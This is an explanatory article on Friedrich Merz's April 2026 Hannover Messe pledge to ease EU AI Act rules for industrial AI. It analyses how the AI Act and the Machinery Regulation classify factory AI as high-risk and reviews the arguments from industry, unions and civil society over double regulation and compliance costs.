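# Friedrich Merz's April 2026 Hannover Messe speech on EU rules for industrial AI

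## The speech of 19 April 2026 and its background

On the evening of Sunday, 19 April 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, opened Hannover Messe, the world's largest industrial trade fair, and promised to work for easier European Union (EU) rules on artificial intelligence (AI). He wanted to go further for industrial AI and, if possible, take it out of the "corset" of EU regulation. He was chiefly referring to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for makers and users of AI according to the risk a system poses. Merz, who leads the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU), had been chancellor for just under a year.

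Industrial AI means AI used in making goods or built into industrial products, such as software that predicts when a bearing will fail or a robot that adjusts its grip to each part. It is a political term that the AI Act does not define, so a promise to free industrial AI from the Act leaves unclear which systems would be exempt.

The pledge was based on the reasoning that lighter rules and more computing capacity would bring more AI into German factories and thereby raise productivity. The EU institutions were already renegotiating the AI Act when Merz spoke, and they adopted an amended version in July 2026.

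### The fair and its audience

At Hannover Messe, makers of machinery, electrical equipment, industrial software and energy technology show their products to buyers and politicians. The 79th edition ran from 20 to 24 April under the motto "Think Tech Forward". The Federal Chancellery's *Technological progress and digital transformation* (2026) reports 4,000 participating companies and more than 14,000 new products, while the organiser, Hannover Messe, had expected roughly 3,000 exhibitors. AI featured in all the exhibition areas. Edinger's *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (2026), published in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, lists predictive maintenance systems, AI agents that organise production and robots for assembly-line work among the exhibits.

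The fair's annual partner country in 2026 was Brazil, which had also been the first partner country, in 1980. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva opened the fair with Merz. According to the Brazilian newspaper O Popular, Lula reminded the audience that Brazil's military dictatorship had jailed him, also in 1980, for leading strikes. The two leaders had met twice earlier in the day, and a good part of Merz's speech was about Brazil. He discussed the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, due to take provisional effect on 1 May, and German exports to Brazil, which were worth more than 13 billion euros in 2024.

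Merz also spoke about energy. A war in Iran and the conflict over the Strait of Hormuz had put fuel supplies in doubt, and dpa's *Friedrich Merz* (2026) reports that Lula called the war "madness" from the stage. Merz announced that the National Security Council would soon meet and assured his listeners that diesel, petrol and aviation fuel would stay available, but heise online's *Merz and Lula open Hanover Fair 2026* (2026) notes that he named no concrete measures.

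Most of the grievances that industrialists brought to the Hannover Congress Centrum had little to do with AI. Peter Leibinger, president of the Federation of German Industries (BDI), complained that costs in Germany were too high, called the reforms announced so far timid, and wanted a package agreed by the summer. Bertram Kawlath of the machinery makers' association VDMA asked for structural reform instead of short-term crisis management. At the ceremony itself, Gunther Kegel, president of the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, demanded lower taxes, a leaner welfare state, a more flexible labour market and less bureaucracy, and conceded that companies also had work to do. It was easier for a chancellor to promise to argue for a looser AI law than to promise tax cuts or a smaller welfare state.

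Industry had also asked for this promise. Before the fair, Kegel had called for a more "industry-friendly" AI Act, and his association had complained for some time of double regulation. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026), a later account of the fair, cites a report in the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche* that many entrepreneurs there appealed to Merz to stop the flood of new rules, and that he took up their call. However, the pledge may have come before those appeals, since Merz made it at the opening ceremony, the evening before the fair's official first day. The associations had published their demands well before the ceremony.

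### The AI Act and how the EU makes its laws

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after about three years of negotiation, and its provisions take effect in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few practices, such as systems designed to manipulate people or exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups. High-risk systems are allowed on the market only if they meet detailed requirements, including risk management, good training data and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves most other AI alone. AI that serves as a safety component in a machine can fall into the high-risk class, so the detailed requirements can apply to AI used in factories.

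Three institutions make such a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes it. The European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each work out a position on the draft. It becomes law only when both adopt the same text. Their negotiators usually settle that text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. In the Council, a law on AI needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

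In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, after pressure from European and American technology companies and from member states. A Bloomberg report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), gives a delay of up to 16 months for the high-risk rules as one of the main proposals. German industry wanted the amendment to go further. According to ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), a central proposal in the talks was to anchor the AI requirements for industrial products in the safety laws that already govern those products, so that an industrial robot would no longer have to satisfy two sets of rules. Merz joined the debate late, eighteen days before Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May.

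As German chancellor, Merz has no vote in the European Parliament or the Council of the EU. He sits in the European Council, the summit of heads of state and government, which sets the EU's political direction but passes no laws. The German constitution lets him set the guidelines of government policy, so he can decide what German ministers and diplomats ask for in Brussels, as far as his coalition partner goes along. Germany has just under a fifth of the EU's population, which gives it the most weight in Council votes, but it cannot get a law through the Council alone, and blocking one takes at least four governments. Merz can also lobby through his party, the CDU, which belongs to the largest group in the Parliament and includes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, but he cannot instruct the group or her.

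The Bundestag, the German parliament, cannot exempt German factories from an EU regulation, because regulations apply directly in every member state. National law can settle matters such as who supervises compliance. A bill then before the Bundestag gave that task to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy grids.

### The passage on AI

Press reports of the evening carry five sentences by Merz on AI. The fullest English account, heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, is translated from German and begins with his remark that AI plays a significant role, above all in industrial applications.

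Merz then made a pledge, which Edinger prints in German. It opens with "Ich werde mich dafür einsetzen", roughly "I will work for", which commits him to effort but not to a result. Given a chancellor's position in EU lawmaking, he could hardly have promised more. His first aim is to ease ("erleichtern") European AI regulation. He did not limit this to industry or indicate which duties should go. His second is to take industrial AI, if possible, "aus dem gegenwärtig zu engen Korsett", out of the currently too tight corset, of the EU's AI rules. English translations of the verb he used here, "herauslösen", differ a good deal. Most English-speaking readers will have seen the Reuters agency story, *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*.

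| Version | What happens to industrial AI | Condition | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, in Edinger | "herauslösen" (detach) | "wenn möglich" (if possible) | a corset that is too tight |
| heise online | "freeing" | "if possible" | a corset that is "too narrow" |
| Reuters | "exempt" | "where possible" | a "straightjacket" that is too tight |
| Bloomberg, in The Star | "extricating" | none in the quoted words | an "overly restrictive straitjacket" |

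"Herauslösen" means taking a part out of a whole, and it doesn't indicate whether other rules would then apply to that part. "Exempt" is a legal term with a narrower meaning, that the duties no longer apply, and a German speaker could have used "ausnehmen" to say that. The German sentence therefore fits two quite different policies. Industrial AI could lose its AI-specific duties altogether, or those duties could move out of the AI Act and into the law on machines and other products, as ZVEI wanted.

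Edinger took the pledge in the wider sense, as a blanket exemption for industry, and warned that it would remove most of the Act's protection against high-risk systems. Some industry statements that week support this reading. On the Monday, Kegel called additional laws for industrial AI superfluous for the time being. But the narrower reading is probably closer to what the government wanted. It matches the demand then under discussion in Brussels and the position Merz's digital minister took the next day. It also suits Merz's metaphor, since a complaint that a corset is too tight is about the fit. The agencies' word, "straitjacket", is harsher, and Merz did not use its German equivalent, "Zwangsjacke".

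The translation also changed the condition slightly. "If possible" makes the whole undertaking depend on whether it is legally or politically feasible, while Reuters' "where possible" suggests that some industrial uses would be exempted and others would stay under the Act.

According to heise online, Merz justified the pledge by saying that the EU could not go on as Brussels had planned "many years ago", when it had no idea of the scale AI use would reach. In Bloomberg's stronger translation, the scale of AI applications had not been "even remotely anticipated".

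Merz has a point about the dates, but if the rules for factory AI are bad, lack of foresight is only part of the explanation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the 2026 fair, Siemens presented an AI agent that writes control code for automation systems, sets up configurations and checks its own output. It is hard to believe that anyone drafting the law in 2021 had such a product in mind. But negotiators worked on the text for another year after ChatGPT appeared and added rules for large general-purpose models. Germany took part under Merz's predecessor, Olaf Scholz, and Edinger recalls that Germany, France and Italy won numerous relaxations and exceptions near the end of the negotiations. Lack of foresight also explains less about the rules for machines than about those for chatbots, because the first draft of 2021 already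 covered AI that performs a safety function in machinery.

In the last two sentences, Merz said AI would contribute to greater efficiency and productivity, better use of resources and, "above all", lower costs, and so make industrial production more competitive. His audience had been complaining about costs for months. He gave no figures or dates, and in the reported sentences he did not claim that lighter regulation would produce these gains. That link comes from the opening line of the Reuters story, according to which industrial AI will need more regulatory freedom to boost productivity. It is a natural inference, since Merz discussed regulation and the gains together, but it needs its own evidence.

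The same opening line from Reuters also says that industrial AI needs more freedom than other kinds, "such as consumer use", a contrast repeated as the story spread. Reuters does not present those words as a quotation from Merz, and none of the sentences that heise online, Bloomberg, Edinger or the chancellery attribute to him mentions consumers. He may have implied the contrast, since taking industrial AI out of a law leaves other AI under it. Roland Busch, chief executive of Siemens, made the comparison on the record at the fair, telling Bloomberg that the AI Act and the EU's Data Act wrongly treat industrial AI like consumer applications. On present evidence, the comparison is Busch's argument and Reuters' summary rather than Merz's own words.

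The government's English-language account of the evening is less complete than the news agencies' reports. The Federal Chancellery's *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026) reproduces the remarks on efficiency, resources, costs and competitiveness nearly in full, along with the points on Brazil and fuel supplies. Both this page and the chancellery's longer article about the fair omit the pledge to change the AI rules. The omission may not be deliberate, since the page offers only "the most important points in brief", and its editors may have thought the gains from AI would interest readers abroad more than a dispute over an EU regulation. But a foreign reader who relied on the page would learn that Merz favours AI without learning that he wanted to change the law.

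### The speeches of 20 April

Merz stayed in Hanover on the Monday and opened the German-Brazilian Economic Days, a business conference at the fair, with a speech. He also spoke at "Industrial AI: From Strategy to Scale", an event held by "Made for Germany", an initiative of almost 130 companies that have announced investments of around 800 billion euros in Germany. There he greeted Busch as the representative of the initiative's founders. It is easy to confuse this speech with the one from the night before because their subjects were so similar.

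The second speech, printed in full in the government's bulletin as *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz* (2026), does not repeat the pledge on the AI Act. Merz began by defending the time he spends on EU affairs against critics who call him a "foreign chancellor", and said that what fails in Europe will fail in Germany too. He promised that his government would press for better European conditions for business and for cuts to what he called excessive European bureaucracy. He then responded at length to the complaints about slow reform, admitting that Germany had neglected reform for at least a decade and that his own government was behind schedule. He gave a timetable: a health reform in cabinet the following week, pensions after that, and an income tax reform in January 2027.

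He was more cautious about AI than at the opening. He told the companies that enthusiasm in industry went together with scepticism among many people, and even fear of losing their jobs. He argued that Germany could no longer choose whether to use AI, because companies already did, but could still choose how responsibly to use it. He said the country was among the leading nations in applying AI, especially in industry, and was under heavy pressure in innovation and investment. He thought computing capacity and language models would not be enough for growth, and that Germany and Europe needed their own secure access to every link in the chain, from chips and cloud services to models and data. He also restated the government's targets for data centres.

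The only passage on changing the law concerned data. Merz suspected that AI's greatest potential lay in small and medium-sized companies, which hold large amounts of data but use too little of it. His government was open to changing the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, "or other regulations" if better use of data required it. The privacy law governs what companies may do with information about people, while the pledge of 19 April concerned the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems. The offer was also weaker than the pledge, because Merz had promised the night before to push for changes and was now only open to them if they proved necessary. He was talking about access to data when he mentioned "other regulations", though the phrase might be broad enough to include the AI Act.

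Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs and state modernisation, spoke at the fair that Monday after a tour of the halls. His speech, published in the bulletin as *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), is the more useful text from that day on the government's actual position on the AI Act. He said Germany had taken part in the work on the AI omnibus from the start and would continue to do so, but that the Council's proposal did "not go far enough". He asked for more room for product development and an end to double requirements on high-risk AI systems, particularly in industries that the EU already regulates. He was satisfied with the German bill to implement the AI Act, saying the government had carried over the EU rules one to one, without adding national requirements or complicating the existing supervision of products.

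Wildberger was criticising the position of a body in which his own government sits, so Germany had evidently not got what it wanted from the other member states by April. His demand is easier to test than Merz's corset metaphor, because it is possible to check whether a company has to meet two sets of requirements for the same machine. If it does, legislators can remove the overlap while keeping the substance of the protection.

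Merz attributed only part of the problem to regulation from Brussels. He said the biggest obstacle was the complexity Germans had created themselves through layers of rules and administration, and that companies trying to grow often fail in their dealings with public authorities before they fail in the market. He also described Germany as world-class at inventing but mediocre at scaling up, with brilliant prototypes that too seldom become platforms, and he named the supply of capital as an unsolved problem. Changing the AI Act would not improve the supply of capital.

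## How EU law covered AI in factories when Merz spoke

On 19 April 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply to any manufacturer. Under the timetable in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the official version of the AI Act, the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, including one on inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but makers of AI built into products had until 2 August 2027.

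Machinery law was also changing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that has no provisions on machine learning. Under the AI Act's original timetable, its duties would have applied to robot makers just over six months after the new machinery rules did.

Merz was therefore attacking rules that did not yet apply but that companies were already preparing for. His complaint still had some basis, because a machine being designed in spring 2026 might well go on sale after August 2027, and its designers had to decide early whether its AI would count as high-risk.

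They had little official help with that decision. The AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, a month after the speech. The draft does not bind the courts and may still change, but it is the best available evidence of how the authorities understood the original text.

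### AI as part of a product

The AI Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as first adopted, excludes systems that simply carry out rules written by people. A controller that opens a valve at a set pressure is therefore not AI under the Act, and much conventional factory automation works the same way.

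An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, and Article 6(2) covers AI with certain uses, whatever product it is in.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

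Under the original Article 3(14), part of a product or AI system counts as a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". According to the European Commission, whether a part has a safety function depends on what the provider intends, as shown by the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. But danger from failure depends on how the system behaves, so a maker can't escape the definition by marketing a product as an efficiency tool.

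The draft uses gas appliances as an example. Software that optimises combustion is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that learns when a household wants its heating on is not a safety component, because a fault leads to a cold room or a higher bill. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the definition as the Commission interprets it "expansive".

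The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act. The component must be intended for a safety function, its failure must endanger people, its maker must sell it separately, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. Under the Commission's draft, only the AI Act's definition counts for classification under that Act. The same software could therefore be a safety component under one law and not under the other.

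Outside assessment narrows the field again. Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements, and for most machines the maker does it alone. The Machinery Regulation makes exceptions for the categories in its own Annex I, which is a different list from Annex I of the AI Act:

- Part A has six categories, and their makers must always bring in a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Two of the six concern machine learning. They are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.
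- Part B has nineteen categories, including hand-fed woodworking machines, certain metal presses and protective devices that detect people. Their makers may assess the product themselves if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements.

Most other machinery, including an ordinary industrial robot, is in neither part.

It is debatable whether Part B products meet the AI Act's condition. The condition in Article 6(1) is that a product "is required to undergo" outside assessment, and a press whose maker follows the standards is not. The European Commission still counts Part B, arguing that legislators chose these products for closer scrutiny and that manufacturers should not be able to choose their own risk class by choosing a procedure. It cites a recital in the EU's 2025 toy safety law, which states this rule for toys. That is rather weak support for applying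 the rule to machinery, and a company could reasonably reply that an assessment it may lawfully skip is not required.

The dispute might have made little difference at first. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, notes that there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation in August 2026. Without them, makers of AI-based Part B products would have had trouble using the self-assessment option.

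A bigger uncertainty is the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which is not among the 38 terms the Machinery Regulation defines. Cristal Standards (2025), in a commentary for industry, asks whether the phrase covers only systems that go on learning after sale or also models that learn during development and then stay fixed. Most industrial models are fixed, so the broader reading would cover many more of them. The regulation's rules on risk assessment suggest the narrower reading, because they refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of behaviour that the maker can foresee when the machine goes on sale, and a fixed model will not evolve after that point. But this is an inference from one passage, and a cautious manufacturer might not want to rely on it.

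### Section A and Section B

Even when an AI system meets both conditions, the AI Act may directly impose almost no obligations on its maker, depending on which of Annex I's two sections lists the relevant product law.

Section A lists twelve laws that follow the EU's standard model for product safety. They cover products including machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's full requirements as well as those of the product law.

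Section B lists eight laws on cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and aviation, where authorities traditionally approve products under separate, detailed technical rules. For high-risk AI in these products, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply. Article 112 covers reviews of the Act. Articles 102 to 109 amend the product laws so that the Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under them. A car maker thus has no duty under the AI Act to keep logs or check training data for a lane-keeping system. It would have such duties only if the Commission wrote them into vehicle law.

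AI systems on a single tractor can fall under different sections. The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors, which have their own law, but covers machinery mounted on them. If the AI that steers a tractor and the AI that controls a sprayer mounted on it were both high-risk, the steering AI would fall under Section B and the sprayer AI under Section A.

On 19 April 2026, machinery was in Section A. ZVEI wanted to anchor the AI requirements in product safety law, and moving machinery to Section B would do roughly that. The AI in a robot could still be classified as high-risk, but machinery law would set out the maker's resulting duties, and their strictness would depend on what the Commission put there.

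### AI listed by its use

Article 6(2) applies to the uses listed in Annex III, whether or not a product law covers the AI system. The list spans eight areas. Most of them, such as migration, policing, education and the courts, have little to do with manufacturing, but three can matter in a factory.

The most important Annex III category for factories is employment. It covers AI for recruiting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring and evaluating workers, and allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. These systems are covered even if they put nobody at risk of physical injury. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, which reproduces the legislators' explanation, says they are included because they can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights.

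The second area is critical infrastructure, where the list covers safety components used in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An ordinary factory is not infrastructure of this kind, but a company that sells control software to grid operators may well be affected. The third area is biometrics, where the list includes remote identification of people but not a factory gate that only checks whether an employee's face matches their pass.

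Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment that a person then makes. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to AI that profiles people, and AI in products has no equivalent exemption.

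The high-risk rules were due to apply to these uses on the general date of 2 August 2026, a year before they were due to apply to AI in products. So when Merz spoke, the nearest requirements were less than four months away and concerned personnel software more than machines.

### What a maker of high-risk AI must do

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A factory that buys the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. A manufacturer that trains a model for its own production line is both provider and deployer.

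The Machinery Regulation sets separate requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times. The maker must prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine itself generates while learning. For example, a robot may learn a faster way to pick up a part, but only within the speed limit that protects people. The table compares these and related provisions with the AI Act's.

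| Subject | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous process over the system's whole life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights | Risk assessment for the machine's lifecycle, including hazards from planned self-evolution | Large on safety; fundamental rights only in the AI Act |
| Data quality | Training, validation and test data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | No comparable standard for training data in the safety requirements | Little |
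| Documentation | Technical file before sale, kept for ten years | Technical file for the machine | Large; one combined file is enough |
| Logging | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Data on safety decisions kept for one year, records of safety software versions for five | Large, with different periods |
| Human oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Operators must be able to stop the machine, and it must communicate planned actions comprehensibly | Large |
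| Accuracy and security | Declared accuracy, resistance to errors, attacks and manipulated data | Control systems must withstand faults and foreseeable malicious interference | Large on security; declared accuracy only in the AI Act |
| Quality management | Written system covering thirteen aspects, from design control to management responsibility | Full quality assurance as one of several assessment options | Partial |

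The AI Act also requires the provider to draw up a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. If a system turns out not to comply, the provider must correct, withdraw or recall it.

The AI Act and machinery law overlap most where both deal with physical safety and least on training data, which machinery law traditionally had no reason to cover. A welding robot doesn't need representative data if people have programmed every movement, but a camera system trained only on images of workers in yellow vests may fail to detect one in grey. The AI Act's data requirements may therefore be its most useful addition for safety functions that depend on machine learning.

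In the rows with a large overlap, the duties are mostly similar and seldom conflict. A maker that keeps the data on safety decisions for a year also satisfies the AI Act's six-month minimum for those records. The European Parliament and Council anticipated some duplication, so the AI Act lets makers of Section A products include their AI testing and paperwork in the procedures that product law already requires, and merge the two sets of risk and quality management. Conformity assessment follows the product's own procedure. The Commission concludes in its draft that a company can comply with both laws "within a single compliance framework", though German industry disputes that this works in practice.

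### Four systems from the factory floor

Software that predicts machine wear is probably the most familiar kind of industrial AI. For example, a program might analyse the sound of a conveyor motor and warn that a bearing will fail within two weeks. It is AI because it infers a prediction from data. Its purpose is to avoid downtime, and if it misses the fault, the conveyor stops and the company loses some production. The European Commission does not treat purely financial loss as endangerment, so the program is not a safety component and no further analysis is needed.

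On the Commission's reading, the same software is high-risk if it monitors the brake that stops the ram of a hand-fed metal press. The Commission's draft names detecting wear in parts whose failure could hurt people as a safety function, and Part B of the machinery list includes presses of this type above certain limits of speed and travel. If the software monitors the brake of a machine in neither part of the list, it is still a safety component but not high-risk, unless it keeps learning and so brings the machine into Part A.

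A camera system that checks castings and pushes faulty ones off the belt is easier to classify. The Commission does not regard quality control of aspects unrelated to safety as a safety function, and a mistake by the camera means scrap or an unhappy customer. The answer is the same for brake discs, although a cracked disc could kill someone, because the definition concerns the product that the AI is part of, which here is the sorting machine and not the disc or the car. Sorting machines are also absent from the machinery list, so the camera would not normally meet the outside-assessment condition even if its ejector arm could injure a worker.

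With a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near, there is no doubt about the safety function. The Commission uses almost exactly this system as its machinery example, and EUROGIP names vision systems that detect humans among the devices to which both laws could apply at once. Yet the outside-assessment condition produces an odd result, which depends on how the system reaches the customer and whether it goes on learning:

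- If a supplier sells the vision system separately, it is a protective device that detects people and falls under Part B. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it falls under Part A. The Commission would call it high-risk in both cases.
- If the robot maker builds the system in and it is self-evolving, the machine falls under Part A in respect of that system. It is high-risk, and a notified body must assess it.
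- If the robot maker builds in a model that no longer learns, the answer depends on the undefined term. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", the robot is in neither part of the list, no outside body has to assess it, and the vision system is not high-risk.

Read literally, the text seems to make a worker's protection depend on whether the camera was supplied separately, and it is hard to see why it should. Of the four systems, the one that most plainly guards human life is the hardest to classify.

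Software that assigns tasks to workers is classified under Article 6(2), so safety components and notified bodies are not relevant. Its classification depends on the basis on which it assigns work. A program that gives the next job to whichever qualified welder is free probably falls outside Annex III, because it takes no account of behaviour or personality. One that scores welders on speed, errors and punctuality and gives the best jobs to the highest scorers is high-risk. On its help site for companies, the European Commission reaches the same conclusion about a shift scheduler in retail and logistics that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and ratings, because the ranking affects their pay and prospects. The exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to apply, because scoring people's performance at work is a clear case of profiling. By contrast, the Commission exempts a manufacturer's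 tool that only compiles attendance records into monthly reports for managers.

The provider of such scheduling software may carry out the conformity assessment itself, but would still have had to meet all the listed duties from August 2026. Moving machinery to Section B would not have removed any of those duties.

### How much industrial AI is high-risk

The Commission's draft describes high-risk products as only a "sub-set" of those that the Annex I laws regulate, and gives no percentage. To estimate costs in its 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications would be high-risk.

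In 2023, the Munich organisation appliedAI classified 106 AI systems from companies' various business functions against the draft law. It judged 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent not, and could not settle the remaining 40 percent. The sample was neither random nor limited to factories, and legislators later changed the text, so the result can't serve as an estimate for German industry. The large undecided share is perhaps the more useful figure, and the difficulties with Part B and "self-evolving" suggest that the final law left plenty of doubt for machine builders too.

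The rules themselves are a better guide to industrial AI than these percentages. Much of what industry promotes as industrial AI predicts maintenance needs, checks quality, saves energy or plans production. Such systems can be high-risk only if a failure could hurt someone or if they evaluate workers. Even when a failure could hurt someone, AI in a machine is not high-risk unless the machinery list covers it. The Siemens agent that writes control code, shown at the 2026 fair, would normally not be high-risk either, because it is a design tool and not a component of the finished machine. Systems outside the high-risk class had no high-risk duties, so taking industrial AI out of the AI Act would not have removed any. The companies that stood to gain were mainly those that build AI into safety functions and those unsure whether they do.

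## The arguments for and against lighter rules for industrial AI

Between February and May 2026, industry associations, trade unions and campaign groups wrote to the EU institutions about which product laws belong in which section of the AI Act's Annex I. The European Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B. The Act's high-risk duties would then no longer have applied directly to AI in machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices and the other Section A products.

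The industry bodies represent companies that would have to comply. BDI (2026) published its position on 23 February under the heading "Industrial AI must be viewed as an opportunity, not a risk". On 12 March almost 50 associations, including BDI and ZVEI, signed the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels federation that represents digital companies. Technology firms followed on 10 April with the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from BSA, the Business Software Alliance, whose co-signatories include the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. Many of these signatories' members sell software to manufacturers. The signatories also asked for more time to comply with labelling rules for AI-generated content, which matter little in a factory.

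The opponents were a more mixed group. Thirty-two organisations signed HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 April. HOPE represents hospitals, and the other signatories included the European consumer organisation BEUC, the doctors' committee CPME and several digital rights groups. TÜV Verband and TIC Council, whose members earn their living by testing and certifying products, also signed. Forty civil society groups signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which is mainly about fundamental rights and hardly mentions machines. The trade union federation industriAll Europe wrote *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) on 6 May, the day before the provisional deal. It represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, who both operate the machines and depend on the companies that build them.

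### Double regulation

Machine builders complain that they already comply with strict safety law and that the AI Act makes them prove the same things again. Shortly after Merz's speech, Hartmut Rauen, deputy executive director of VDMA, most of whose members are mid-sized companies, said that "machine safety is already strictly regulated – including the use of AI". He thought the EU could simplify the rules without opening loopholes. A Siemens spokesman told the news agency AFP that the Machinery Regulation was "a proven framework for safe industrial systems" and warned of "duplicate assessments, contradictory requirements and unnecessary bureaucracy" (Free Malaysia Today, *Siemens warns EU risks falling behind on AI due to red tape*, 2026).

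Calling the regulation "proven" is an overstatement because it did not yet apply, and manufacturers' long experience with the older directive offers little guidance on machine learning. The spokesman's reported remarks include no example of a contradiction, and DIGITALEUROPE referred more cautiously to "potentially conflicting" documentation and assessments. The complaint about duplication is stronger, since both laws require a risk assessment and a technical file.

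In recital 37 of the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council responded to the argument that the AI Act duplicates product law. They wrote that the Act's requirements address risks inherent to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, and complement product law "without duplicating" it. They also pointed to the three articles that let makers merge the paperwork: Article 8(2) for testing and documentation, Article 9(10) for risk management and Article 17(3) for quality management.

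For example, a company that builds presses might want a camera to stop the ram when a hand comes near. It already has to assess the danger of crushing. Under these articles, it would add to the same file how often the camera misses a hand in poor light or in an unfamiliar glove, and how the company tested for that. This would add work without duplicating the existing assessment. industriAll Europe relied on the same provisions when it called the move to Section B unnecessary.

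Recital 37 is less convincing about how the rules work in practice. In it, Parliament and Council ask the Commission to publish guidance on using the three articles by 1 August 2027, one day before the AI Act's product rules were originally due to apply. Companies had a right to merge their paperwork but little official help in doing so. Five recitals later, Parliament and Council also concede that applying the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act together "might lead to overlaps", and give this as one reason for treating machinery differently. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that nothing is duplicated, unless recital 37 is read as describing what the law is meant to do.

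They did accept that the compliance burden had turned out "heavier than expected", but blamed technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. If that diagnosis is right, moving a product from one section to the other does little by itself, because someone still has to write the standards. BDI said the notified bodies responsible for machinery, medical devices and cars were "already operating at capacity", so extra AI checks could delay sales. Associations of testing companies nevertheless signed the letter asking to keep Section A, though even testing companies at capacity may welcome more compulsory work.

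Part of this dispute is factual and could be tested by taking one machine through both laws and counting the hours the second adds, but none of the letters contains such a count. industriAll Europe reasonably asked Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, what "concrete evidence" showed a disproportionate burden for machine makers. Amnesty International and its co-signatories complained that the Commission had proposed the whole omnibus without an impact assessment.

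### What compliance would cost

According to the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission's analysis shows that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk AI system could pay up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 in each later year. The first figure comes from the impact assessment for the original 2021 proposal, which the Commission made before legislators had settled the text.

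The higher estimate, an initial €600,000, comes from a March 2025 study by R. Kilian, L. Jäck and D. Ebel. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, published it with the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm that invests in such companies. The study adds costs that the 2021 figure did not fully capture: compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10 to 20 percent of managers' time. DIGITALEUROPE translates the total into a loss of 30 to 40 percent of profit. Taken at face value, that implies a company with an annual profit of €1.5 million to €2 million. A larger company would lose a much smaller share.

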